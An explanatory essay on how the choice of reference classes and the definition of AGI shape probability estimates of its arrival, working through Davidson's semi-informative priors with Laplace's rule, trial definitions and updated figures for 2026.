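# How the choice of reference classes and the definition of AGI shape estimates of its probability

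## What is a reference class, and why is it hard to find one for AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Some people forecast its arrival by surveying experts, and others by extending trends in what AI systems can do. Others look at how often people have managed comparable things in the past, and how long it took them. This historical approach needs a *reference class*, a set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar to the case at hand. The forecast depends on which cases go into the set, and for a technology without a clear predecessor there are many defensible sets. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applies this approach to AGI at length.

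Such an exercise gives a probability for the arrival of AGI, an event that, unlike a coin toss, can't be repeated to see how often it happens. Davidson therefore offers the report's probabilities as reasonable degrees of belief, not as objective chances. A *degree of belief* measures how strongly a person expects something, given what that person knows. Someone whose degree of belief in rain tomorrow is 10% would think it fair to stake £1 for a profit of £9 if it rains. Two people who know different things can reasonably hold different degrees of belief, but some forecasters are still better than others. Across many forecasts, the events that a good forecaster puts at 10% happen about one time in ten.

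A common starting point for a degree of belief is a *base rate*, meaning how often the outcome of interest occurred within a reference class. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gives an example in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. If you know only that a woman lives in New York City, your best guess of her height is the average for women in the city. If you then learn that her son is the starting centre of his high school basketball team, you should raise your guess from that average.

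In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) divide a forecaster's information into *case data* and *base-rate data*. When forecasting the sales of a new novel, the case data are its author, style and plot, and the base-rate data are the sales of other novels. Kahneman and Tversky's main complaint is that people rely on case data even when these are scanty and unreliable, and give too little weight to the base rate.

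### The curriculum project

Kahneman had seen this happen in one of his own projects. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high school textbook on judgement and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of weekly meetings, the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down, privately, how long a finished draft would take. The answers clustered around two years and ranged from one and a half to two and a half.

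Seymour Fox, a member of the team and an expert in curriculum development, had given an estimate as hopeful as the rest. Kahneman asked him to think of other teams that had developed a curriculum from scratch, and how they had fared from the same stage onwards. Fox said that about 40% of them never finished and that, as far as he could recall, the rest took seven to ten years. When Kahneman asked how their own team compared, Fox rated it slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later, but nobody ever used it.

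Fox had made two incompatible forecasts without noticing. His first took the *inside view*, starting from the details of the project, such as the number of planned chapters and how long the existing ones had taken. His later figures took the *outside view*, which starts from the record of similar cases and ignores the details of the one at hand.

Kahneman and Tversky explain the inside view's tendency towards optimism partly with arithmetic. A plan stays on schedule only if nothing goes wrong, and many things can. If ten independent mishaps each have a 5% chance of happening, there is a 40% chance that at least one will, even though the planner can rightly call each one unlikely. A forecaster who takes the outside view doesn't need to list the mishaps, because the completion times of earlier projects already include their delays.

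One textbook is weak evidence, and Kahneman himself calls the accuracy of Fox's figures "surely a fluke." He defends the outside view on the more general grounds that a well-chosen class indicates roughly where the answer lies. The outside view also has some experimental support. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, recounts a study in which new college students expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their peers. Another group first answered questions about their own entrance scores and those of their peers. Their expectations were 20% lower, though still overconfident.

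Taking the outside view doesn't oblige anyone to throw case data away. Kahneman and Tversky give a rule for combining the two. Suppose that an editor expects a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. Suppose also that the editor, shown any two manuscripts, would pick the better seller 80% of the time. Doubling that share and subtracting one gives a rough index of predictability, here 0.6, which runs from 0 for guesswork to 1 for perfect foresight. The corrected forecast keeps only that fraction of the distance from the class average:

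4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

If the editor's hunches were worthless, the index would be 0 and the forecast would be 4,000. So the less a forecaster can tell from the details of a case, the more the forecast depends on the choice of class.

### Three steps and 172 roads

Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, helped turn the outside view into an official procedure for costing public works. *Reference class forecasting*, as the procedure is known, has three steps:

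1. Choose a class of similar past projects, broad enough for the statistics to mean something and narrow enough for the comparison to be fair.
2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class: what share of the projects ended well, badly or somewhere in between, and by how much.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi did this for the UK Department for Transport in 2004. For roads, they used 172 completed projects. The cost overrun was 10% or less in 40% of these projects, and 32% or less in 80% of them. A department that will accept a one-in-five risk of exceeding its budget should add 32% to the planners' estimate, which turns a £100 million motorway into a £132 million one. If it will accept an even chance of an overrun, it should add 15%. Planners may add less only if they have evidence that they estimate costs better than their predecessors.

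The first practical use came in October 2004, when the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the business case for a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had put the cost at about £320 million, which already included an allowance for contingencies and optimism. Using the department's figures for rail projects, Ove Arup estimated that the project would need a budget of £400 million to have an 80% chance of staying within it.

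Transport suits the method unusually well because many roads have been finished, and each has an estimate and a final cost in the same units. Before grouping the projects, the analysts also checked that those within a category carried statistically similar risks. The choice of class still affects the budget. The department groups guided buses on wheels with roads and guided buses on tracks with railways. Keeping the risk of an overrun to one in five means adding 32% to the estimate for a road and 57% for a railway, so a busway estimated at £100 million needs a budget of £132 million or £157 million, depending on its category.

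### A technology with no earlier case

The obvious reference class for AGI would be earlier AGIs, but there are none, though a few people would now dispute that. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition or a test. Even if everyone accepted that AGI had arrived, one case would not amount to a distribution.

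A forecaster can widen the class until it has members, but then the members resemble AGI less. Kahneman and Tversky describe this trade-off for predicting a book's sales. Other books by the same author may be the most natural comparison, but the new book's sales could easily fall outside their range. All hard-cover novels give a solid distribution, but they may be too varied for a meaningful comparison. Books on the same topic might be the best compromise. It is not clear that a good compromise exists for AGI, and Davidson allows that there may be no class with both high-quality data and close relevance.

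The last step, placing the new case in the distribution, is also doubtful. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss outcomes without precedent, and that the right class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies. He replies that most projects use well-known technology and are new only to the people building them, but AGI doesn't fit that description.

Forecasters of AGI also cannot learn from their mistakes in the ordinary way. Kahneman and Tversky reviewed studies in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value of some quantity. The true value should have fallen outside the range about 2% of the time, but typically did so more than 25% of the time. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature were an exception, which Kahneman and Tversky attributed to repetition and prompt feedback, neither of which is available to forecasters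 of AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that nobody can score forecasters on a one-time event that has not occurred, and hold that historical analogies have limited value for something unprecedented.

One could argue that reference classes shouldn't be used to forecast AGI at all. Kahneman and Tversky themselves called some forecasting problems "essentially unique", such as predicting the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, and thought that experts must rely on case data alone for these. LessWrong Wiki's *Outside view* summarises a related objection from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which is that the experiments favouring the outside view concerned new cases that were very like the old ones. Last year's Christmas shopping is a good guide to this year's,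 but the invention of agriculture is much less like the invention of the Internet. If one person forecasts the Internet's effects from agriculture and another from television, both can claim to be taking the outside view, and the outside view can't settle which of them is right. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis", and it is a version of what philosophers call the reference class problem.

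The objection is a good reason to distrust any single class, but a weaker reason to abandon classes altogether. A forecaster who ignores them still needs a starting probability, and will probably get it from an impression that nobody can inspect. Kahneman and Tversky also suggest a partial solution, which is to compare a different quantity. The costs of developing two very different technologies are hard to compare, but the percentages by which the projects went over budget may be comparable. Something similar is possible for AGI. There is no record of how long it takes to build, but there is a rough record of how often research fields have reached their ambitious goals, and how long they needed. Davidson uses such records, hoping that several weak arguments from different classes can narrow the range of reasonable answers.

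### Davidson's question

Davidson defines AGI as one or more computer programs able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, without costing more than a person would. It could be a single versatile system or a collection of narrower systems working together. A program that matched a good lawyer but cost a hundred times the lawyer's fee would not qualify.

Davidson frames the question with a thought experiment. You go into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, which most people treat as the beginning of AI research. Once a year you learn how much effort has gone into the field, such as how many researchers worked in it and how much computing power they used, and that nobody has built AGI yet. You hear nothing about what AI systems can do, such as playing chess or generating text. In 2021, what probability should you give to AGI arriving by some later year?

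Someone in that position has hardly any case data, so their estimate depends almost entirely on the reference classes. Davidson calls this estimate a *semi-informative prior*. A prior is the probability a person assigns before considering some body of evidence. This one is semi-informative because it uses reference classes and common sense but leaves out evidence about progress in AI. Davidson lists this omission as a weakness of the approach, since some people consider the remaining distance to AGI, and how fast the field is covering it, the most important evidence. The prior is a starting point that can later be updated on such evidence.

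Other forecasters start from the evidence that Davidson sets aside. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) contrasts Davidson's outside view with the inside view of Ajeya Cotra, who in 2020 forecast the arrival of AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), Cotra's forecast rests roughly on assuming that computing power for training is the main bottleneck and estimating how much such a system would need.

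Anyone who wants to answer the question from isolation must make four judgements before reaching a number. The first is which classes to use. AGI is something that a scientific field is deliberately trying to build, but it is also an invention that might transform work and society, and the histories of these two classes may suggest different answers. The second is which cases belong in a class, since membership in a class of "ambitious" technologies that a "serious" field is pursuing depends on how the forecaster reads those adjectives. The third is how relevant each class is. Davidson has better data on how long mathematical conjectures take to resolve than on any other class, but doubts that resolving one is much like developing AGI. The fourth is what counts as AGI. Programs that equalled people at all mental work but could not do physical work such as mending a roof would meet Davidson's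 definition but fail one that required machines to do every human job.

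## How does a starting chance of success become a probability of AGI by a given year?

By the start of 2021, researchers had tried to build AGI for 64 years without success. Dividing successes by years of trying would put the chance of success in the next year at 0/64. Epoch AI points out that the same reasoning would rule out any technology that nobody has invented yet. A usable rule has to allow for a first success and give a lower probability as failures accumulate.

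### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed such a rule for a different question: how likely is the sun to rise tomorrow, if all you know is that it has risen every day so far? Davidson begins by applying it to AGI unchanged. Each calendar year of research is a *trial*, and every trial has the same chance p of producing AGI. Nobody knows p, so the forecaster starts by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each failure then makes the low values more plausible, because failures are more common when p is low. After n failures, the weight on each value of p is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. The average value of p, written E(p), is then

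E(p) = ∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) ÷ 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. E(p) is the forecaster's probability that the next trial will succeed. It falls with each failure, although p itself never changes.

After 64 failures, E(p) is 1/66, or about 1.5%. To find the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, the forecaster multiplies together the chances of failure in each of the next 16 years:

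65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%.

That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

The same rule gives absurd answers for the early years of the field. Before the first trial, n is 0, so E(p) is 1/2. Someone applying the rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance (10/11) of arriving in the first ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast, and people knew this in 1956. A more sensible starting chance would also have led to a figure below 20% for 2036. Davidson compares using the rule to seeing a building that has stood for a month and guessing that it will stand for about one month more, ignoring the fact that most buildings last much longer.

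The answers also depend on the length chosen for a trial, because Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success however short it is. If a trial lasts two years, the first decade contains five trials, and the chance of AGI in that decade is 5/6, or 83%. If a trial lasts a month, the decade contains 120 trials, and the chance is 120/121, or 99%.

### Four inputs

Davidson keeps the structure of Laplace's rule but turns its hidden assumptions into four inputs that a forecaster can set:

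- The *first-trial probability* is the chance of success given to the first trial, before any failure. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
- The number of *virtual successes* fixes how slowly the estimate falls as failures accumulate. Laplace's rule uses 1.
- The *regime start-time* is the date from which failures count. The calculation above used 1956.
- The *trial definition* is the unit of effort that counts as one trial, so far a calendar year.

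The name "virtual successes" comes from a way of picturing the starting belief. Imagine that before the real trials began, the forecaster had already watched some imaginary ones. Laplace's rule is equivalent to having seen one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. More generally, suppose that the forecaster has seen v successes in vN imaginary trials. The share of successes is 1/N, which is the first-trial probability. After n real failures there have been v successes in vN + n trials, so

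E(p) = v/(vN + n) = 1/(N + n/v).

Setting N = 2 and v = 1 gives Laplace's rule again. In the denominator, N represents how hard AGI seemed at the outset, and n/v represents how much harder the failures have made it seem.

The number of virtual successes, v, determines how much failure lowers the estimated chance of success. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 100 years of research then fail. The chance for the next year falls to 1/200 if v is 1, to 1/110 if v is 10, and to 1/1100 if v is 0.1. Davidson finds the last two results hard to accept. If the annual chance really were 1/100, a century of failure would have a probability of about 37%, so it should lower the estimate noticeably, but not by a factor of eleven. A very small change would make sense if many closely similar projects had already shown how hard AGI was, and a very large one if AGI were known to be either very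 easy or very hard. Neither condition holds, so Davidson prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1 and mostly uses 1.

That choice also keeps the arithmetic simple. With v = 1, the next trial succeeds with probability 1/(N + n) and fails with probability (N + n − 1)/(N + n). If it fails, n goes up by one, and the trial after that fails with probability (N + n)/(N + n + 1). Over m trials, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, so the chance that all of them fail is

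(N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1).

Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one success:

m/(N + n + m − 1).

Davidson's central first-trial probability is 1/300, a judgement that draws on four reference classes. With N = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. Before any failures, the formula gives a one-half chance of success within the first N − 1 trials, so a first-trial probability of 1/300 means an even chance of AGI within 299 years of research.

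This approach also removes the problem with the length of a trial, provided that the forecaster sets the chance of success over a period of years and derives the first trial's probability from it. A first-trial probability of 1/300 per year implies a 25% chance of AGI in the first century. To get the same 25% from monthly trials, the first month needs a probability of 1/3589. After 768 failed monthly trials, the chance of AGI in the 192 trials remaining until 2036 is 192/4548, or 4.2%, the same as with yearly trials.

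For other first-trial probabilities, the formula gives these results:

| First-trial probability | AGI within the first 100 years of research | AGI by 2036, given none by the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% |
| 1/200 | 33% | 5.7% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% |
| 1/500 | 17% | 2.8% |
| 1/1000 | 9% | 1.5% |
| 1/2000 | 5% | 0.77% |
| 1/3000 | 3% | 0.52% |

Davidson favours a starting chance of success between 1/1000 and 1/100 and thinks that values outside 1/3000 to 1/50 would be hard to defend. Even within the favoured range, the resulting probability of AGI by a given year varies sixfold.

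### Why the first-trial probability matters most

Davidson tested which inputs mattered by starting from Laplace's values and changing one at a time. Halving the virtual successes cut the 20% to 11%. Moving the start-time between 1800 and 2000 gave results from 7% to 43%. Lowering the first-trial probability to 1/10,000 took the result below 0.2%. Most of these figures are based on an implausible first-trial probability of 1/2, so they are of little use as estimates of AGI's probability, but they show that the first-trial probability is the input that can push the result close to zero.

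With more plausible starting chances, the other inputs matter much less. The next table gives the chance of AGI by 2036 when a trial is a calendar year. Each column after the second changes one assumption.

| First-trial probability | 1956 start, 1 virtual success | 0.5 virtual successes | Start in 2000 | Start in 5000 BC, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 6.4% | 12% | 4.6% |
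| 1/300 | 4.2% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.3% |

Virtual successes and the start-time affect the result only by changing how much past failures lower the estimate. When the starting chance of success is low, failures are expected and lower the estimate little. Under Laplace's rule, 64 failures cut the chance for the next year from 1/2 to 1/66. Starting from 1/1000, the same failures cut it to 1/1064, a fall of 6%.

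The effect of virtual successes is probably even smaller than the table implies. A forecaster who wants roughly a 50% chance of AGI in the first century needs a first-trial probability of 1/100 with one virtual success. With half a virtual success, the forecaster needs a probability closer to 1/50, which raises the result for 2036 from 6.4% to 8.0%.

Choosing the start-time takes more care. One candidate is 2000, around when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable. Another is a much earlier date, since people have tried to automate their work since societies began. Davidson weights earlier years by world population, economic growth or technological progress, because a year in the Bronze Age produced far less new technology than a year in the twentieth century. The 7,000 years before 1956 then count as between 139 and 220 modern years. Counting every year since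 5000 BC as a full trial would instead add almost 7,000 failures and reduce the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%, whatever the first-trial probability.

Within this framework, the long record of failed attempts is not enough to make AGI very unlikely soon, although sceptics often argue that it is. Even with the weighted start in 5000 BC and Laplace's generous starting chance, the probability of AGI by 2036 is still 5% to 7%. To get as low as 1%, a sceptic must also have thought at the outset that AGI would probably take many centuries.

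A more basic objection is that the chance of success surely wasn't constant. AGI was less likely to arrive in 1957 than in 1970, because nobody could have done all the necessary work in a year. Davidson tests this with models in which researchers must complete several independent tasks to reach AGI. With the chance of AGI in the first century held at about 25%, a model with two tasks raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and one with 100 tasks raises it to 6.9%. The estimates rise because these models shift probability from the first decades to later ones.

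That result depends on the forecaster not knowing how many tasks remain. If the forecaster knew that three independent tasks were each still unfinished after 64 years of attempts, Laplace's rule would give each task a 20% chance of completion by 2036, but the chance of completing all three would be only 0.8%. Assuming a constant chance is therefore a tolerable simplification for a forecaster isolated from information about the remaining tasks, but it could mislead one who knows what is left to do.

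### Counting researchers or computing power

A calendar year counts as one trial whether ten people or ten thousand worked on AI in it. Davidson therefore also tries two units that depend on effort. In one, a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years devoted to AI so far.

Why a percentage, and not a single researcher-year? If every researcher-year counted as a trial, a field that grew exponentially would pack more and more trials into each year. A thousand years of failure would then leave the forecaster as hopeful about the next year as ever. The percentage also fits a model of research by the economist Charles Jones, in which the level of technology A grows at the rate

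dA/dt = δLA^φ.

Here L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ measures how far past progress helps or hinders further progress. Davidson argues from the history of research that φ is below 1. If that is right, adding up the progress over time makes A proportional to R^(1/(1 − φ)), where R is the total number of researcher-years. Each 1% increase in R then raises A by a fixed percentage, which is about 2% when φ = 0.5. If AGI is equally likely to arrive during each 1% improvement in technology, it is also equally likely to arrive during each 1% increase in R.

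The new unit needs its own first-trial probability. Davidson chooses it so that the two definitions agree for a field that grows at a typical rate, for which the model is the 4.3% average annual growth of American research between 1930 and 2014. AI grew faster, at roughly 11% a year judging by the number of published papers. Each calendar year of AI research therefore contained about two and a half times as many trials as a typical field's. In the units of the earlier formula, the 64 years of failure become 160 and the 16 years to come become 40:

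40/(300 + 160 + 40 − 1) = 40/499, or 8%.

The probability roughly doubles rather than rising two and a half times, because faster growth adds to the failures as well as to the future trials. The result also depends on the growth rates. Estimates of AI's growth ranged from 3% to 21% a year, which gives a probability between 3.2% and 11%. If research fields typically grow at 8.6% a year, the central figure is 5.1%.

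The other unit is computing power, or *compute*. Each trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount anyone has used to develop an AI system. Using this unit requires a forecast of spending. Davidson starts from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2020 for about $4.6 million, and assumes that a dollar will buy 100 times as much compute in 2036. The largest training run by then would use about 2,200 times as much compute as GPT-3 if it cost $100 million, and about 2.2 million times as much if it cost $100 billion.

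The forecaster must also decide how many doublings of compute are equivalent to one doubling of research. OpenAI found that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, which is about five and a half halvings. Total research effort roughly doubled over the same period, so Davidson concludes that one doubling of research is equivalent to about five doublings of compute. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 per calendar year, the chance of AGI by 2036 is then 7% if the largest training run costs $100 million and 13% if it costs $100 billion.

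Davidson's central figure for compute, 15%, is higher because it also averages in three models that set their scale using biological quantities. One gives AGI an even chance of arriving by the time a training run uses as much compute as a human brain does in 30 years. The other two take as their reference point the compute of all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, and start counting failures only once AI systems have used as much compute as a brain does in two weeks. AI systems passed that threshold so recently that hardly any failures count. Davidson acknowledges that the biological models depart from the spirit of the exercise, because the isolated forecaster is not supposed to have estimates of how much compute AGI needs. A good part of the rise from 4% to 15% therefore comes from later start-times and extra information rather than from the new unit.

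### The overall estimate

Davidson's overall estimate is about 8% for AGI by 2036. It averages over the three trial definitions and reserves a 10% initial weight for the possibility that AGI is impossible. The low and high estimates come from changing several inputs in the same direction:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
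| Regime start-time | 1956 | mostly 1956 | mostly 2000 or similarly late |
| Cost of the largest training run by 2036 | not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The range from 1% to 18% covers the results of inputs that Davidson finds plausible. It is not a statistical margin of error, and someone with other intuitions could get a different range from the same formulas. Davidson regards anything beyond the first significant figure as meaningless, and the central estimate appears as 8% in some places and 7.5% in others.

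### The same calculation at the end of 2026

Almost six more years have now passed. If 2026 ends without AGI, which people who share Huang's or Brockman's view would dispute, there will have been 70 failures. With calendar-year trials and one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/100 then gives a 10/179, or 5.6%, chance of AGI in the ten years to the end of 2036. The central value of 1/300 gives 10/379, or 2.6%, and 1/1000 gives 0.9%.

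The fall from 4.2% to 2.6% mostly reflects the shorter time left. At the start of 2021, the chance of AGI within the next ten years was 10/373, or 2.7%, so six more years without AGI have barely changed the ten-year chance. In 2021, Davidson made a similar adjustment to the overall estimate for readers who felt able to rule out AGI by 2025, lowering it from 8% to 4.6%.

The 2.6% leaves out all evidence of progress in AI, so it is not a current forecast. It would be the same whether the best systems of 2026 could barely play draughts or could do most office work.

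The forecaster does, however, know about compute, and the 2021 assumptions about it already look too low. The central estimate assumes that no training run up to 2036 will cost more than $1 billion. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, with data up to July 2026, puts the most expensive run to date at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* projects that, if the trend continues, the largest runs will pass $1 billion by 2027, nine years before 2036.

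Comparing amounts of compute supports the same conclusion. If prices fall as Davidson assumes, $1 billion would buy about 6.5 × 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in 2036. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶, or some 1,700 times as many as GPT-3. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run would reach the level assumed for 2036 within two years of Grok 4.

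These figures cover only the final training run, which is a small part of what developers spend. Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on compute for research and development in 2024 went on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Davidson would have preferred to count all the compute used in AI research, but used the largest single system because it was easier to measure and forecast. Total spending has since grown. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, although that sum isn't limited to research.

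Higher spending by 2036 raises the estimate because it means more trials. In Davidson's average of the compute models, assuming a $100 billion training run instead of a $100 million one raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 11% to 20%. But much of that growth in spending has already happened, and the trials it paid for have not produced AGI. A forecaster who updates the spending assumption must also count those failures, so the 20% would overstate the remaining chance.

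## What do four reference classes say, and how do vague terms change the answer?

Davidson's central first-trial probability is 1/300, and no historical record yields that number directly. Hardly any ambitious project succeeds in its first year, so, as Epoch AI points out, a count of those that did would be too sparse to use. Davidson works backwards instead, from how often efforts have succeeded over several decades or how often rare events have occurred. Some of the four reference classes yield an estimate, and others only a limit:

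| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious field is trying to build | above 1/3000; about 1/300 (conservative) or 1/50 (optimistic) | above 0.5%; about 4% or 12% |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 or, more strictly, 1/300 | below 9% or 4% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 8% |
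| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | about 6% |

The last column assumes calendar-year trials, a 1956 start and one virtual success. Davidson picked these classes because they could yield numbers, not because they were the four most relevant to AGI. He considers all the arguments fairly weak. A reasonable person could differ from any of the figures by a factor of three or more. For a figure of 1/300, a factor of three either way gives a range of 1/900 to 1/100, or a 1.6% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036.

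### Ambitious technologies that a field is trying to build

Davidson finds this class the most informative, because building AGI has been an explicit aim of AI research from the start. The class covers serious fields in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). A technology counts as feasible if a large share of experts think it will eventually be possible and a reasonable share think it may take only a few decades. AGI met both conditions in surveys of AI researchers before 2021, and about forty organisations were working on it.

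The ideal evidence would be the success rate of fields with ambitious goals. Davidson's supplement on this class, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, contains a list of successes instead:

| Advance | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| From no knowledge of electrons or quanta to the standard model of particle physics | 1895 | 1970 | 75 |
| From no knowledge of the strong nuclear force to the atomic bomb | 1930 | 1945 | 15 |
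| From Lavoisier's list of elements to the periodic table | 1789 | 1871 | 82 |
| Understanding how DNA carries genetic information | 1927 | 1957 | 30 |
| Rapid reading, writing and editing of DNA | 1927 | 2020 | 93 |
| Most of today's classes of antibiotics | 1900 | 1962 | 62 |
| From no sustained powered flight to the jumbo jet and the moon landing | 1900 | 1969 | 69 |
| From the first general-purpose digital computer to 3 billion internet users | 1945 | 2015 | 70 |
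| From the first solar panel to 2.6% of the world's electricity | 1881 | 2017 | 136 |
| Electrification of the United States and Britain | 1880 | 1960 | 80 |
| From the first commercial steam engine to 80% of American power | 1712 | 1860 | 148 |

The mean is 78 years and the median is 75, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/76. The supplement gives a naive range of 1/100 to 1/50, with 1/50 as the optimistic estimate for readers who think that AGI resembles the quicker successes.

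The supplement gives four reasons for its conservative estimate of 1/300. AGI may be more ambitious than anything on the list. It may also consist of thousands of specialised systems, which could need separate breakthroughs and take more than a century to finish. Researchers may do worse at reaching goals set in advance than at exploring freely and developing whatever they find. Finally, the list contains only successes, so Davidson divides the estimate by three. But dividing 1/100, the low end of the naive range, by three already gives 1/300, so the other three reasons affect the estimate only if they are why the calculation starts from the low end.

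The lower limit depends on a judgement about overconfidence. The supplement recommends giving AGI more than a 3% chance within the first 100 years of effort and more than a 1% chance within the first 30, and both conditions lead to roughly 1/3000. Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter account of the same work, favours at least 5% within the first 50 years, which leads to roughly 1/1000. The lowest defensible forecast for 2036 is 0.5% under the first standard and 1.5% under the second. The list of successes can't show which standard is right.

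Many entries fit the description of the class only loosely. Physicists in 1895 were not trying to write down the standard model, and nobody selling steam engines in 1712 was trying to supply 80% of American power. The periodic table is a discovery, not a technology. Four of the durations (for computers, solar panels, electrification and steam) measure how long an invention took to spread. The durations for steam engines and solar panels begin when a working device appears, which is the point at which the duration for AGI would end.

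These inconsistencies have little effect on the estimate. The whole list gives a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. Without those four durations, the median is 69 years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/70 and an 11% chance. The four alone have a median of 108 years, which corresponds to 1/109 and 8.5%. The forecaster's assumptions about efforts missing from the list matter far more.

### Technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020

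If AGI deserves a reasonable chance because a STEM field is trying to build it, so do the other ambitious goals of STEM fields. A forecaster who applies this reasoning to all of them may predict far more breakthroughs than normally occur, and Davidson uses this reference class to check for that. Suppose STEM fields were trying to build ten high-impact technologies in 2020, and the expected number to arrive in a ten-year period is below 0.5. Davidson concludes that the first-trial probability should then be below 1/100. A stricter assumption, with an expected number below 0.25, lowers the limit to 1/300.

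The stated assumptions don't produce those limits. Ten technologies with a 1/100 chance each year for ten years give

10 × 10 × 1/100 = 1 expected success,

which is twice the number allowed. Keeping the total to 0.5 requires a limit of 1/200, and keeping it to 0.25 requires 1/400.

Past failures may explain the gap. If all ten technologies had already failed for 64 years, as AGI had, a first-trial probability of 1/100 would give each a 10/173 chance of arriving in the next ten years. The expected number of arrivals would be 0.58, or 0.27 with a first-trial probability of 1/300. Both are close to the intended totals, but all ten probably hadn't failed for that long. The gap may also exist because some of the ten could arrive without having a high impact, since a technology needed only a 10% chance of being transformative to make Davidson's list.

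If we accept the assumptions, the correction lowers the highest permissible chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 5.7% with a limit of 1/200, or to 3.3% with a limit of 1/400. A 3.3% maximum would rule out Davidson's central estimate of 4.2%.

The reading of "high impact" affects both the length of the list and the number of arrivals the forecaster expects in a normal decade. If a looser reading doubles the list to 20 technologies and the forecaster still expects 0.5 arrivals, the limit falls from 1/200 to 1/400. But a looser reading should also count more past developments, which raises the number expected in a decade. If that number doubles as well, the limit stays at 1/200. The vagueness distorts the estimate when someone reads the phrase loosely for the list of current projects and strictly for the historical record, because AGI then looks less likely than it would if either reading were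 used for both.

However "high impact" is defined, the calculation limits only the average chance of the ten technologies, and AGI's chance could be higher. A forecaster could expect 0.5 arrivals in total and still give AGI a chance of 1/50 a year, or about 0.2 arrivals in the decade, if the other nine accounted for the remaining 0.3. Unlike AGI in AI research, most items on the list are not central aims of their fields, so some difference of this kind seems plausible. Davidson considers the class highly relevant in principle, because a method that makes unrealistic predictions elsewhere should not be trusted, but has very little confidence in the precise numbers.

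### Developments that transformed work and society

Programs that could do nearly all mental work would probably change society a great deal, and changes on that scale are rare. Some people reject AGI as unrealistic for this reason. Davidson quantifies this objection. AGI is only one of the developments that could transform society, so its chance of arriving in a given year should be lower than the chance that at least one such development arrives that year.

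Davidson counts two past cases: the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. Two cases in 10,000 years would put the annual chance at 1/5000. But Davidson again gives more weight to years with more technological progress, and assumes that a year of 2% improvement is twice as likely to bring a transformative development as a year of 1% improvement.

On this assumption, estimates for 1957 range from 1/40 to 1/130, depending on how much progress one thinks people have made throughout history. These estimates treat all of history as equivalent to between 80 and 260 years at the modern pace. The full report uses the strictest figure, 1/130, as its upper limit, and the shorter account rounds this to 1/100.

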